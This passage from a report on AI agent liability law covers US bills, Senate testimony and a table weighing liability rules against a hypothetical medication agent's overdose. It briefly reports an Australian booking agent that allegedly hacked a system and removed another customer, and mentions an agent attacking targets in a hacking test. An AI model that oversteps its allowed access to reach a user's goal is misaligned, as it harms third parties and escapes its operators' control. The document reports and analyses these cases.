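The bill's standard is recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. That is harder to prove than the carelessness required under ordinary negligence law. But it depends on what people at the company knew and decided, which their emails and test plans can show even when nobody understands the model. For example, a decision to run a hacking test without safeguards is much easier to examine than the agent's reasons for attacking a particular target.

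Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing state law could support claims against AI companies, but that laws requiring proof of intent fit AI badly because legislators wrote them for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended preserving agents' written reasoning, which would support a rule on missing records. Most Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about falling behind China. On the day Hawley announced his bill, the White House published safety commitments that AI executives had signed and that President Trump called "morally binding".

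On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. It would make it easier for third parties, meaning people who never dealt with the developer, to sue developers over harm done by their AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Axios gives an example from Australia, where a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

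The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, addresses unexplained behaviour more directly. It would apply product liability law to AI and allow private claimants and the federal and state attorneys general to sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a note from the law firm Leake Andersson, adds that a court could infer a design defect from the circumstances of the harm. Like the malfunction doctrine, this inference would leave the burden of persuasion with the patient.

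### The medication case under each rule

Suppose the developer has good test records in both versions of the case. In the first, the court is sure that the tenfold overdose injured the patient but can't decide whether the agent was defective or whether a safer design was reasonable. In the second, the agent changed her dose slightly every day while her health declined, and the court can't decide those questions or whether the doses caused the decline.

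| Rule | Tenfold overdose | Months of small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden | Developer wins, because she hasn't proved a defect | Developer wins, because she has proved neither defect nor causation |
| Severe harm | Patient wins, if one lasting injury is severe enough | Developer wins, because causation is unproved |
| Missing records | Developer wins if it saved what it could and examined the model's internals; otherwise patient wins | Developer wins, unless the missing records concern causation too |
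| Production only | Developer wins, because its test records are enough | Developer wins for the same reason |
| Audit safe harbour | Developer wins if audited; otherwise patient wins | Developer wins, because causation is unproved |
| Foreseeable harm | Patient wins, because wrong doses are foreseeable and the developer can't rule out a safer design | Developer wins, because she must first show that the agent harmed her |
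| Closed development | Patient wins against a closed developer, because the logs show the agent's order; a registered developer wins if it met the standard | Patient wins against a closed developer, which can't rule out its agent; a registered developer wins if it met the standard |
| Strict liability for defects | Developer wins, because she hasn't proved a defect | Developer wins for the same reason |
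| Truly strict liability | Patient wins, because the agent's order injured her | Developer wins, because causation is unproved |
| Liability for reckless design | Developer wins, because nothing shows recklessness | Developer wins for the same reason |
| Compensation fund | The fund pays her without deciding on a defect | The fund pays her if it gives claimants the benefit of the doubt on causation |

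Most of the rules that help the patient with the overdose don't help the patient who declined slowly, because they shift the burden of proving defect to the developer but still require her to prove causation. Shifting the burden on causation as well would expose the developer to many false claims. Suppose 100,000 patients use the agent each year, 5,000 of them would have declined anyway, and the agent makes another 100 worse. All 5,100 could sue, and in nearly every case neither side could prove whether the agent caused the decline. The developer would therefore pay almost nothing for the 100 injuries it caused if the patients bore the burden, and about 51 times what it should if it bore the burden itself.

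A court has to choose between these results, but a fund can divide the money. If each injury is worth $600,000, the 100 that the agent caused come to $60 million, or about $12,000 for each of the 5,100 patients. The developers would pay the right total, but the patients the agent harmed would get only 2% of their losses.
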